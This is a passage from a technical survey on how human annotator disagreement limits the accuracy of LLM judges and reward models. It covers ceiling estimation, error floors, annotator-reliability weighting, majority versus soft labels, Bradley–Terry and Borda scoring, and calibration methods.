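The proof assumes that the judge can work out the most common label for each item. A judge that lacks information the annotators used may not be able to do this, in which case it can score below human agreement however well its developers train it.

Suppose annotators read a whole conversation, but the judge sees only the last reply. In the running example, suppose this leaves the judge with an even chance of guessing the label on a sixth of the unanimous items. Those items make up 10% of the total, so the judge's best score falls 5 points, from 84.0% to 79.0%, below the 80.8% that people reach with each other. Showing the judge the whole conversation would restore those points, so they are not part of the limit that disagreement imposes.

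Richie and colleagues tested this by giving their annotators a second variable that the classifier did not have. They also varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, and whether the classifier's answers were noisy. The classifier scored above human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Seven of the eight failures involved a noisy classifier. In the last, the annotators shared one standard, applied it very consistently and relied heavily on the hidden variable.

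Differences between the annotators helped the classifier, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. It also won in a case the researchers considered realistic, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, their standards differed slightly and the hidden variable had a modest effect.

Richie and colleagues suspect that the false belief that human agreement limits a judge's score survived partly because older systems missed much of what people respond to. Those systems usually fell short of human agreement and did better on tasks where people agreed more, so agreement looked like a ceiling. James notes that results from language-model judges now cast doubt on this belief. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, a language-model pipeline matched three experts on 95.7% of labels, while the experts matched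 each other on 92.6%.

### What a ceiling depends on

Inoshita defines the label distribution relative to the annotator population, the guideline, the context that annotators see and the set of labels. Changing any of these can raise or lower the highest score a judge can reach, even if the text being judged stays the same.

The population affects the ceiling most when groups within it disagree. If the 60/40 items split perfectly by age, a judge tested only on older people or only on younger people could reach 100%. A judge given each annotator's age could reach 100% on the mixed population too. The 84.0% ceiling applies to a judge that must give the same answer for every annotator.

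The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much guidelines can affect the highest score a judge can reach. People giving their own view of what was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, so a judge could match one person's answers at most about 85% of the time. People following detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, so the ceiling was at least that high. A score of 90% would be impossible on the first task but below the ceiling on the second.

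Adding context can raise or lower the highest score a judge can reach. Supplying a missing fact may help people agree on a label, but a longer passage may increase disagreement, as it did in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment.

Finer labels usually give people more ways to disagree. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion, Inoshita's simplest estimate of the lowest possible error is 22.7% with four categories and 25.8% with seven.

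If a judge scores clearly above its supposed ceiling, Inoshita treats the result as a warning that something may be wrong, not as evidence of superhuman ability. The test labels may have leaked into the judge's training data, or the researchers may have calculated the ceiling under a different scoring rule. They may also have estimated the ceiling too low, which is easy when each item has only about three labels for estimating p.

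## Estimating the ceiling from a few labels per item

The formula for the ceiling uses p, the share of annotators who would give each label to an item. Researchers don't ask the whole population of annotators, so they estimate p from the labels they have, often only three to five per item. The obvious way to estimate it gives a ceiling that is too high.

If 60% of people would call an item harmful and 40% would not, three annotators will all give it the same label 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The majority share, meaning the share who chose the more common label, then looks like 100%. The rest of the time they split two to one, and it looks like 67%. The average estimate is therefore 76% (0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.667), while the true majority share is 60%. Averaging over many such items doesn't remove the error, because the majority share among three annotators choosing between two labels is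 never below two thirds.

The table shows the average largest share that researchers would observe for three kinds of item. The last column applies this to the running example, in which people are unanimous on 60% of items and split 60 to 40 on the rest.

| Labels per item | True split 90/10 | True split 60/40 | True split 50/50 | Ceiling in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90.4% |
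| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 88.1% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 86.3% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 84.0% |
| True value | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 84.0% |

Three labels per item give an estimated ceiling of 90.4%, so a judge that scores 84.0%, the best possible, would seem to have more than six points left to gain. The rate at which two people agree does not have this bias, so it can be used to check the estimate. With two possible labels, an agreement rate of 80.8% means that the ceiling cannot be above 89.2%, so the estimate is impossible.

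### Relabelling with a hundred annotators

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) show how misleading five labels can be. They used sentence pairs from two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, whose annotators had judged whether a statement was definitely correct given some context, definitely incorrect, or neither. To create a new dataset, ChaosNLI, they selected 3,113 pairs on which only three of the original five labels agreed and collected 100 new labels for each.

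The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These rates are high because annotators already disagreed about the selected pairs. The changed pairs make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets they came from.

Items with the same three-to-two split among five annotators can split very differently when 100 more people label them. One context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called the statement correct, but 93 of the next 100 chose "neither". Another item, about a person gliding with a parachute, also began at three to two, and the new annotators split 50 to 50. If only 7% of people would call the headphones statement correct, at least three of five annotators would do so about three times in a thousand. This will happen occasionally among thousands of items,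 though differences between the old and new annotators may also explain some of the changes.

Even when five annotators all agree, a larger group may not. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy, which measures how spread out the labels are, was 0.31. It would have been zero if all 50 labels for each pair had matched, and it was 0.80 on the contested SNLI pairs.

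Even 100 labels per item don't always identify the majority label. When a second group of annotators gave 100 labels to each of 200 SNLI pairs and 200 MNLI pairs, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

To estimate a ceiling, it is usually better to collect many labels on a few items than a few labels on many. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels in the running example, where the true ceiling is 84%. Three labels on each of 1,000 items would give an estimate of about 90%, with a margin of error of one point, which excludes the true value. Twenty labels on each of 150 items would give about 85%, with a margin of three points, which includes it.

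Comparing two models reliably may also take many annotators. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), modelling how annotators behave across items raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on the DICES chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

Estimating a ceiling for an existing dataset depends on what its makers published. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers. The papers often did not report agreement figures or how researchers had settled disagreements, especially when the labels were for evaluating a model.

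### Estimating the lowest possible error directly

If researchers knew the shares exactly, they could easily estimate the ceiling. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the error floor, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, or 100% minus the ceiling. With two possible labels, the floor is the average across items of the smaller share, which is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.4 for a 60/40 split. The calculation doesn't use the items themselves, so a hospital could do it without storing patient records. With exact shares for 1,000 items, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about two percentage points of the true floor 95% of the time.

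The bias returns when the shares are based on only a few labels. Ishida and colleagues show that it disappears if the true majority label for each item is known. On the 60/40 item, the share of "harmful" labels among three annotators averages exactly 60% over repeated samples. The bias comes from switching to the share for "not harmful" whenever that label gets the majority. But ChaosNLI shows that finding the true majority label can take many annotators.

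Even with many labels per item, the estimated floor can be wrong if those labels were collected under different conditions from the ones used to score the classifier. Ishida and colleagues estimated the floor from CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 tiny photographs. One classifier's error on the original labels was below that floor, which should be impossible. The researchers checked whether it had overfitted to the test images, but its error was also below the floor on a fresh set. A better explanation is that the original labels began as search terms for full-size photographs, while the new annotators saw shrunken versions and were less certain. When the researchers scored the classifier against the new annotators' labels, its error was level with the floor or slightly above it.

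Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that, with m labels per item, the small-sample bias falls roughly as 1/m on clear items and as 1/√m on evenly split ones. For a two-category version of CIFAR-10H, they prove that the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 56 under the earlier bound.

A cheaper approach is to ask an expert or a language model how likely each item is to be harmful. These probabilities are called soft labels, and they are often tested for calibration. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the items it rates 70% likely to be harmful really are harmful.

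Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the error floor. Suppose half the items are clearly harmful, half are clearly harmless, and a model gives every item a 50% probability of being harmful. The model is perfectly calibrated, because half the items it rates at 50% are harmful. But the floor estimated from its probabilities is 50%, when the true floor is zero.

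A similar problem could affect Ishida and colleagues' estimate for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They calibrated reviewers' average scores against the final decisions and put the error floor for predicting acceptance between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year. If the decisions also depended on qualities of the papers that the scores didn't reflect, someone who read the papers could achieve an error rate below that floor.

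Ushio and colleagues' solution requires soft labels that rank the items correctly, even if the values are wrong. It sorts the items by soft label, takes one human label for each, and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the soft label rises. With enough items, the estimate approaches the true floor. They tested this on six real datasets by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimated floor rose to match. The method was among the best on most of them, as was a simpler one called Platt scaling. Their proof covers only two-label tasks. A developer using a language model's soft labels would need a well-labelled sample to check that the model ranks items as people do.

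### Correcting for annotators' inconsistency

Too few labels make the ceiling look too high, but annotators' slips can make it look too low. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, an item they all agree on will have a 90/10 split.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to recover each annotator's primary label, meaning the one they would give most often if they labelled the item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. If there are two labels and annotators depart from their primary label with probability f, they will contradict themselves on a repeated item with probability 2f(1 − f). For example, if they contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items, f is 10%.

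The method then corrects each observed share, s:

corrected share = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

When f is 10%, the correction changes a 90/10 split to a unanimous one and a 60/40 split to 62.5/37.5. The researchers then draw a new set of labels from the corrected shares and score the judge against those labels.

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to estimate f for every item, so Gordon and colleagues group items with similar levels of disagreement. When there are no repeated labels, they borrow a technique from recommender systems that predicts an annotator's label from the labels of similar annotators. They treat its errors as slips by the annotator, so a person with a firm but unusual opinion can look careless. On Jigsaw, a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, repeated labels gave an average f of 12.2%, while the recommender technique gave 16.3% on the data used to fit it and 22.2%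 on new data. Their method also sets negative shares to zero, which erases any genuine minority smaller than f.

The best-known result from this work is an AUC of 0.73 on the Jigsaw data, where AUC is the chance that a judge gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one. This is the score of a hypothetical judge that always gives the majority label, tested against the corrected labels of individuals. Actual models had reached 0.95 before the correction. The 0.73 is easy to mistake for their corrected score because the paper's abstract describes the correction as lowering performance from 0.95 to 0.73.

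A judge that gives graded scores could have a higher AUC than 0.73, which Gordon and colleagues treat as a limit for any classifier. In the running example, if half of all labels are "harmful", a judge that gives only the majority label has an AUC of 0.84, while one that reports the exact shares has an AUC of 0.94. Studying yes-or-no judges makes sense because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Still, the fall from 0.95 to 0.73 probably exaggerates how much disagreement limits a toxicity judge.

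### Putting a range on the ceiling

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Inoshita combines corrections for small samples and for annotators' slips. The main dataset is GoEmotions, which averages 3.4 annotators per item.

The method first pools information across items. In the running example, three annotators would agree on 71.2% of items. Someone who knew the make-up of the dataset could work out that 84% of those items are truly unanimous and that the rest are 60/40 items on which three people happened to agree. This correction gives the correct ceiling of 84.0%. In practice, researchers must estimate the make-up of the dataset from the same few labels. Inoshita assumes a mixture of several types of item, some nearly unanimous and others divided.

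Three labels per item cannot confirm such an assumption. In a second dataset where every item has a split of about 89 to 11, three annotators would also all agree on 71.2% of items. If each label is the majority label equally often in both datasets, no number of extra items with three labels each would distinguish them, even though their ceilings are 84.0% and 89.2%. A fourth label per item would start to distinguish them.

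Inoshita therefore reports a range for the error floor. The low end uses the observed shares without correction. On yes-or-no emotion labels, the estimators from Ishida and Ushio's groups give this same value, so they share its bias. The high end comes from the NSB estimator, which initially treats all levels of disagreement as about equally likely. In a simulation with three labels per item and a true floor of 26.1%, the low end was 7.2 points too low and the high end 6.4 points too high. The range contained the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets. The pooled estimate was almost exact on average, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions that it assumes.

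The next step divides each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the floor and the other for scoring the classifier. Using the same labels for both can make the score much too high. In the running example, the majority label of three annotators matches their own labels 90.4% of the time, but matches a fourth annotator's label only 81.2% of the time.

Inoshita then corrects for slips with a model in which each annotator sometimes gives a random label. With so few labels, the correction removes too much disagreement. In a test with simulated slips and as many labels per item as GoEmotions has, the estimated slip rate was 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%. The corrected floor is therefore probably too low, so it can serve as a cautious lower bound.

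Finally, a fixed rule limits claims about how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable. A claim must hold for the lowest estimate of the floor, after correcting for slips, and at the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval. It must also hold whether the emotions are grouped into four categories or seven.

With seven categories, the error floor was between 0.258 and 0.391 before the correction for slips. The main classifier's error rate was 0.388, so it might already be at its limit or be able to improve by as much as 13 percentage points. The unavoidable share of its error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and the treatment of slips. A share above 1 is impossible, so the highest estimates of the floor are probably too high. The only claim that met the rule was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. Better models might remove most of the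 remaining error or almost none of it.

The estimates also varied widely for offensiveness and irony, whose datasets had about five labels per item. On BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with an average of 8.5 labels per item, the range for the floor was about 5 points wide, compared with 10 for GoEmotions with four categories. More labels should narrow the range, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

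## Judges that predict the majority view

A developer who has measured how much people disagree must still decide what the judge should predict. Developers usually choose one label per item, made by combining several annotators' labels, and use it as the gold label for training the judge or checking its prompt.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained judges on 9,615 replies from online-shop chatbots. Three annotators had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the judges learned to predict the annotators' average rating for each quality, rounded to a whole number. The researchers left the underlying language models unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors that the model receives before the text. Agreement with the averaged ratings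 rose for all four models on all three qualities. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test data to pick the better of two versions of each soft prompt.

If three annotators score a reply 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, which none of them chose, and the majority vote is 5. A judge trained on either number learns a single score and nothing about the disagreement.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

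A simple vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative for combining medical histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients. Their method estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers:

1. Guess each item's label, usually by taking the majority label.
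2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each label to each kind of item.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the result overturns a two-to-one vote. Here it is with harm as the requirement, in a dataset where 20% of replies are harmful:

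| Annotator | Says "harmful" when a reply is harmful | Says "harmful" when it is harmless | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Not harmful |

The probability that a reply is harmful and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The reply therefore has an 11% chance of being harmful. This chance is low in large part because only 20% of replies are harmful. If half were, it would be 34%, and the reply would still probably be harmless, contrary to the majority vote.

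The method can also use labels from biased annotators. Someone who is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right, because the calculation reverses their labels. Someone who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the reply has no effect on the result. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method fails if too many annotators are always wrong.

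### When one majority label is enough

A majority label is a good target if the developer needs one decision per item, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and most disagreement comes from slips. Voting then removes most of the slips, and a judge that gives the most common label makes the fewest errors.

Taking a majority vote can reduce noise even when the developer cares about how opinions differ. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained classifiers on politeness ratings and tested how well they predicted the label distributions of new annotators from different demographic groups. Training on majority labels often worked better than training on all the individual labels. For offensiveness, the researchers found no significant difference between the methods.

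The best decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that letting through a harmful reply is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and that the share of people who call a reply harmful equals the probability that it is harmful. Blocking is then better whenever that share is above 10%. A reply that 30% of people call harmful should be blocked, even though its majority label is "not harmful".

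Making the judge more cautious only partly solves this. A judge trained on majority labels learns the probability that most of a panel will vote "harmful", which differs from the share of people who would say so. For the reply that 30% of people would call harmful, that probability is 22% with three annotators and 10% with nine, and it approaches zero as the panel grows. Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable but makes it harder to recognize a reply that a substantial minority considers harmful.

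### Views that a vote removes

A reply that splits people 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1 if the panel is large enough. With a small panel, the label for the first reply is close to random, since a majority of three annotators will choose the 51% view only 51.5% of the time. Yet training treats their verdict as being as certain as a unanimous one.

The views of a group that often disagrees with everyone else can disappear from majority labels. If the group makes up 20% of annotators, its members will hold a majority on about 6% of randomly chosen panels of five and 0.4% of panels of fifteen. The judge's developers may never notice, because the judge can score very well against majority labels without giving the group's answer.

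*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on their feedback, it will mention the grant less often. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

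Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a reply 10 points better for the 20% of users who could receive it and 1 point worse for everyone else. The average gain is 1.2 points, but users vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it. Their votes record which reply each person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving extra weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring intensity is sometimes an advantage.

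### When careful annotators look unreliable

Weighting annotators by reliability can make things worse for a minority. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats a consistent difference in standards as a pattern of errors.

Suppose that minority annotators never make mistakes but see 30% of items differently from the majority. Measured against the majority's labels, they look 70% accurate. Majority annotators make mistakes on 5% of items, so they look 95% accurate. In a simplified version of the method that Gao and Zhou (2013) describe, each annotator has a single accuracy. One majority annotator's label multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 19 (0.95/0.05), while three minority annotators who agree multiply the odds for their label by about 13 (0.7/0.3, cubed). One majority annotator would outweigh three minority annotators, even though the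 three would win a simple vote.

Ivey and colleagues simulated this problem with 150 annotators, 80% of them in one group and 20% in the other. Some annotators labelled at random part of the time. Each of the 500 items had five labels, and the groups held opposite views on "divisive" items. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods stayed accurate about the larger group's views but became less accurate about the smaller group's. This was inevitable because a method that gives each item one label must be wrong about one of the groups whenever they disagree.

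The estimates of annotators' reliability are more informative. NUTMEG, the researchers' own method, allows each group its own true label. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid and Skene's method. The simulation favoured NUTMEG, because the data followed its assumptions and it was given each annotator's group. The correlations did not differ significantly between the groups, but MACE could still have treated the groups unequally, because subtracting the same amount from every minority annotator's estimate would leave the correlation within that group unchanged.

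### Reward models follow average win rates

Developers often ask annotators which of two replies is better, then use the answers to train a reward model, a judge that gives each reply a numerical score. The usual training method, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends on their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

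It might seem that a reply most people prefer would get the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores instead follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
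|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Reply A beats reply B by 60 to 40, but B gets the higher score because everyone prefers B to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a predicted average win rate equal to its actual average. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so a reply with a higher average must get a higher score. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

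The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any score to any reply. Real reward models are more restricted. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if scores must be a weighted sum of a reply's features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

Researchers disagree on whether following average win rates is a fault. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls the outcome counterintuitive in an example with the same proportions, where five people rank three colours. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. In the example above, 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that must give everyone the same reply. Average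 win rates also provide an answer when majority preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A stronger objection is that the result depends on which other replies the developer includes. Everyone agrees that C is worse than B, but removing C makes A the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that adding similar options can change the winner under a Borda count. A developer could therefore change which reply the judge prefers by sampling different alternatives, without any annotator changing their mind.

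Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would win with 0.60.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the majority winner and the Borda winner coincide if people's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that reward models respect pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison. But the "majority" for each pair is then that person's choice, which may not match what most people prefer.

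Pooling comparisons can also mix answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time. One trained on both the harmlessness and helpfulness labels did so 25.1% of the time, because its data didn't record which question each annotator had answered.

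### Judge accuracy and human agreement in UPHELD

Judges usually match majority labels more often when people agree with each other. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows this with UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models proposed the next turn at each point in a conversation. Five annotators then rated how similar each proposal was to the scriptwriter's turn in content and style, and whether the proposal was a reasonable reply.

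All five annotators agreed on about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33. The researchers grouped the items by how many annotators had given the most common label, then measured how well language-model judges agreed with that label:

| Annotators who gave the most common label | 1–5 judge | 1–5 judge that also explains | Yes/no judge | Yes/no judge that also explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
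| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.755 | 0.72 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The yes/no judges score higher partly because they have fewer options to choose from. Within each column, the score rises with human agreement.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. That may be true, but even a perfect judge would do worse on the disputed items, because a new panel might well choose a different label. The unanimous items may also be unusually easy, because UPHELD includes, by design, random replies and paraphrases of the scriptwriter's words, and people agreed most about these.

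Human disagreement explains only part of the judges' poor performance. On items where all five people gave the same label, the 1–5 judge scored only 0.63. Most of that shortfall is probably the judge's own error, so a better judge could score higher.

Testing only on unanimous items would make a judge look much better than it is in ordinary use. In UPHELD, it would also discard about three quarters of the data. Reporting scores at each level of agreement, as Subasic and colleagues do, is more informative than a single average.

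### The case for majority labels

Majority labels give developers one clear target per item, and a vote is easier to explain to users than a statistical model of annotator reliability.

When most people agree, majority labels are also stable. If people split 90 to 10, two separate panels of five will reach the same majority verdict 98% of the time, compared with 57% if they split 60 to 40. Stability is therefore a good argument for majority labels on clear cases but not on disputed ones, where the choice of target matters most.

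One can also defend using the majority view on democratic grounds, since a vote counts every annotator equally and doesn't require the developer to decide whose opinion is best. For a question such as whether a joke is offensive, that may be fairer than relying on the developer's taste.

But annotators are usually people who took a labelling job, and they are not chosen to represent the chatbot's users. Even a perfectly representative panel could outvote the same group on every item. Democracies often protect minorities with rights that a majority cannot easily remove, but majority labelling has no such protection. The argument is also weaker when the voters have little at stake, as with the high-income students who would rather not read about the Pell Grant.

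## Judges that predict the spread of views

A judge can estimate what share of people would give an item each label, instead of choosing one label. If 60% of people would call a reply harmful, the right answer is 60% harmful and 40% not harmful. A developer who needs a single label can still take the more common one, so a judge that predicts shares doesn't have to be worse at matching the majority.

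### Scoring a predicted distribution

Scoring a judge by how often it picks the majority label does not reward it for predicting the true shares. On an item where people split 60/40, it gets the same score whether it predicts 60% or 99% for the majority label. A proper scoring rule fixes this because the judge's expected score is best when its prediction equals the true distribution.

The most common proper scoring rule is cross-entropy. If pₖ is the share of annotators who give label k and qₖ is the share the judge predicts, the cost in bits is −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ. On the 60/40 item, two judges that both lean towards "harmful" pay very different amounts:

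- A judge that predicts 60% pays 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits.
- A judge that predicts 99% pays 0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 6.64, or 2.67 bits.

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the labels and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the judge's prediction is from the labels. No judge's cross-entropy can be lower than the entropy of the labels, which is 0.97 bits here. The KL divergence is zero for the first judge and 1.70 bits for the second.

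Researchers also use Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two distributions match perfectly. To calculate it, they average the distributions, find the KL divergence of each from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With natural logarithms, the distance is at most 0.83, and between a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split it is 0.38.

Unlike these two measures, the ranked probability score takes account of the order of labels by comparing cumulative shares. On a scale of "harmless", "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful", if an annotator answers "harmless", the penalty is 1 for a judge that was certain of "mildly harmful" and 2 for one that was certain of "severely harmful".

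The choice of measure matters most when each item has few labels. Cross-entropy and the ranked probability score can compare the judge with one annotator at a time, so a judge scores best on average by predicting the true shares. Measures that compare the judge with the observed shares lack this property. If 90% of people would call a reply harmful, three annotators will all do so 73% of the time. A judge that predicts 100% will then be 10 percentage points from the observed share on average, while a judge that correctly predicts 90% will be 15 points away. Jensen–Shannon distance also penalizes correct predictions. If people split 60/40 on an item, a judge that reports exactly 60/40 will have an average distance of about 0.20 from the observed shares of three annotators.

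### Training on shares and adjusting the output

The simplest way to teach a judge to predict how annotators split is to train it on every annotator's label. If three of five people called a reply harmful, the reply appears in the training data three times with the label "harmful" and twice with the label "harmless". Under cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on a single soft label of 60% harmful and 40% harmless.

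In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested soft labels for detecting sexism in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment. Models trained on soft labels made predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments than models trained on majority labels did, but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also could not reliably identify which comments were contested.

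A judge that became less certain about everything would show the same trade-off. In the running example, people are unanimous on 60% of items and split 60 to 40 on the rest. The table gives the cross-entropy, in bits, of three judges that always favour the most common label:

| Probability given to the favoured label | Unanimous items | Split items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every item | 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.08 |
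| 84% on every item | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| The true share for each item | 0 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

Lowering every prediction from 99% to 84% achieves almost two thirds of the possible improvement, even though identical predictions can't show which items divide people. A better average score is therefore weak evidence that a judge can identify those items.

Developers can make this kind of adjustment without retraining the judge. Temperature scaling uses one number to make all the judge's predictions more or less extreme. Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible formula, which can also correct a tendency to overuse certain labels. Both methods use only the judge's output, so two replies with the same predicted probabilities get the same correction, even if people disagree about only one of them.

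Fine-tuning can teach a judge to treat such replies differently, because it changes how the model processes the text. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models mainly to reduce the KL divergence between their predictions and the share of annotators who chose each label, with a smaller penalty for missing the majority label. A few annotators give only a rough estimate of these shares, so at each training step the method searches near the observed shares for the distribution that the model currently predicts worst, and trains on that.

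On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, a model with 7 billion parameters had a divergence of 1.77 before training, 0.74 after training on majority labels, and 0.23 after training on shares. Accuracy against the majority label was almost the same after both kinds of training (89.2% and 89.0%). Altering the targets contributed only a small part of the gain on MNLI, where the divergence was 0.25 without it. It helped more on a set of rated news summaries, where it reduced the divergence from 0.64 to 0.52.

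The judge's written explanations are less informative than its shares. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, each explanation supports one verdict sampled from the distribution and doesn't account for the others.

### Human-Residual Steering

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, propose a method between adjusting a judge's output and retraining it. The model's own weights stay fixed, but a small add-on changes its internal state while it is judging an item:

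1. The model reads the item, and the add-on records its internal state at one layer, along with the probabilities it would have given each rating.
2. From these, the add-on calculates how far to push the internal state in each of a few learned directions, usually eight.
3. The remaining layers process the altered state as usual and produce a new set of probabilities.

The researchers use individual annotators' labels to train the add-on, with the ranked probability score for ordered labels and cross-entropy for unordered ones. The add-on needs no human labels when judging a new item.

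They tested the method on 14 benchmarks, including ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and moral dilemmas. These are the average Jensen–Shannon distances for their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | What it changes | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | Output, using one number | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Output, using a fitted formula | 0.377 |
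| Human-Residual Steering | Internal state at one layer | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning, following Chen and colleagues | Added weights in every layer | 0.338 |

Human-Residual Steering beat every output adjustment on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Results were similar for the other three judges, although the researchers tested one of them on only ten benchmarks. For these three judges, they compared the method with whichever output adjustment had done best on each benchmark's test data, which made it harder for the method to win.

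Still, Dirichlet calibration alone achieved 88% of the improvement from 0.565 to 0.352. The original judge was badly overconfident, and calibration can correct much of that overconfidence without looking at the item again. The ranking also depends on the measure. By KL divergence, Dirichlet calibration beat Human-Residual Steering on 8 of the 14 benchmarks in one of the three runs.

Most of the benchmarks have about three annotators per item, so even a perfect judge would be some distance from the observed shares. ChaosNLI is the clearest test because each item has 100 labels. On ChaosNLI, the distance fell from 0.371 to 0.198, which is slightly better than Dirichlet calibration (0.214) but worse than fine-tuning (0.184).

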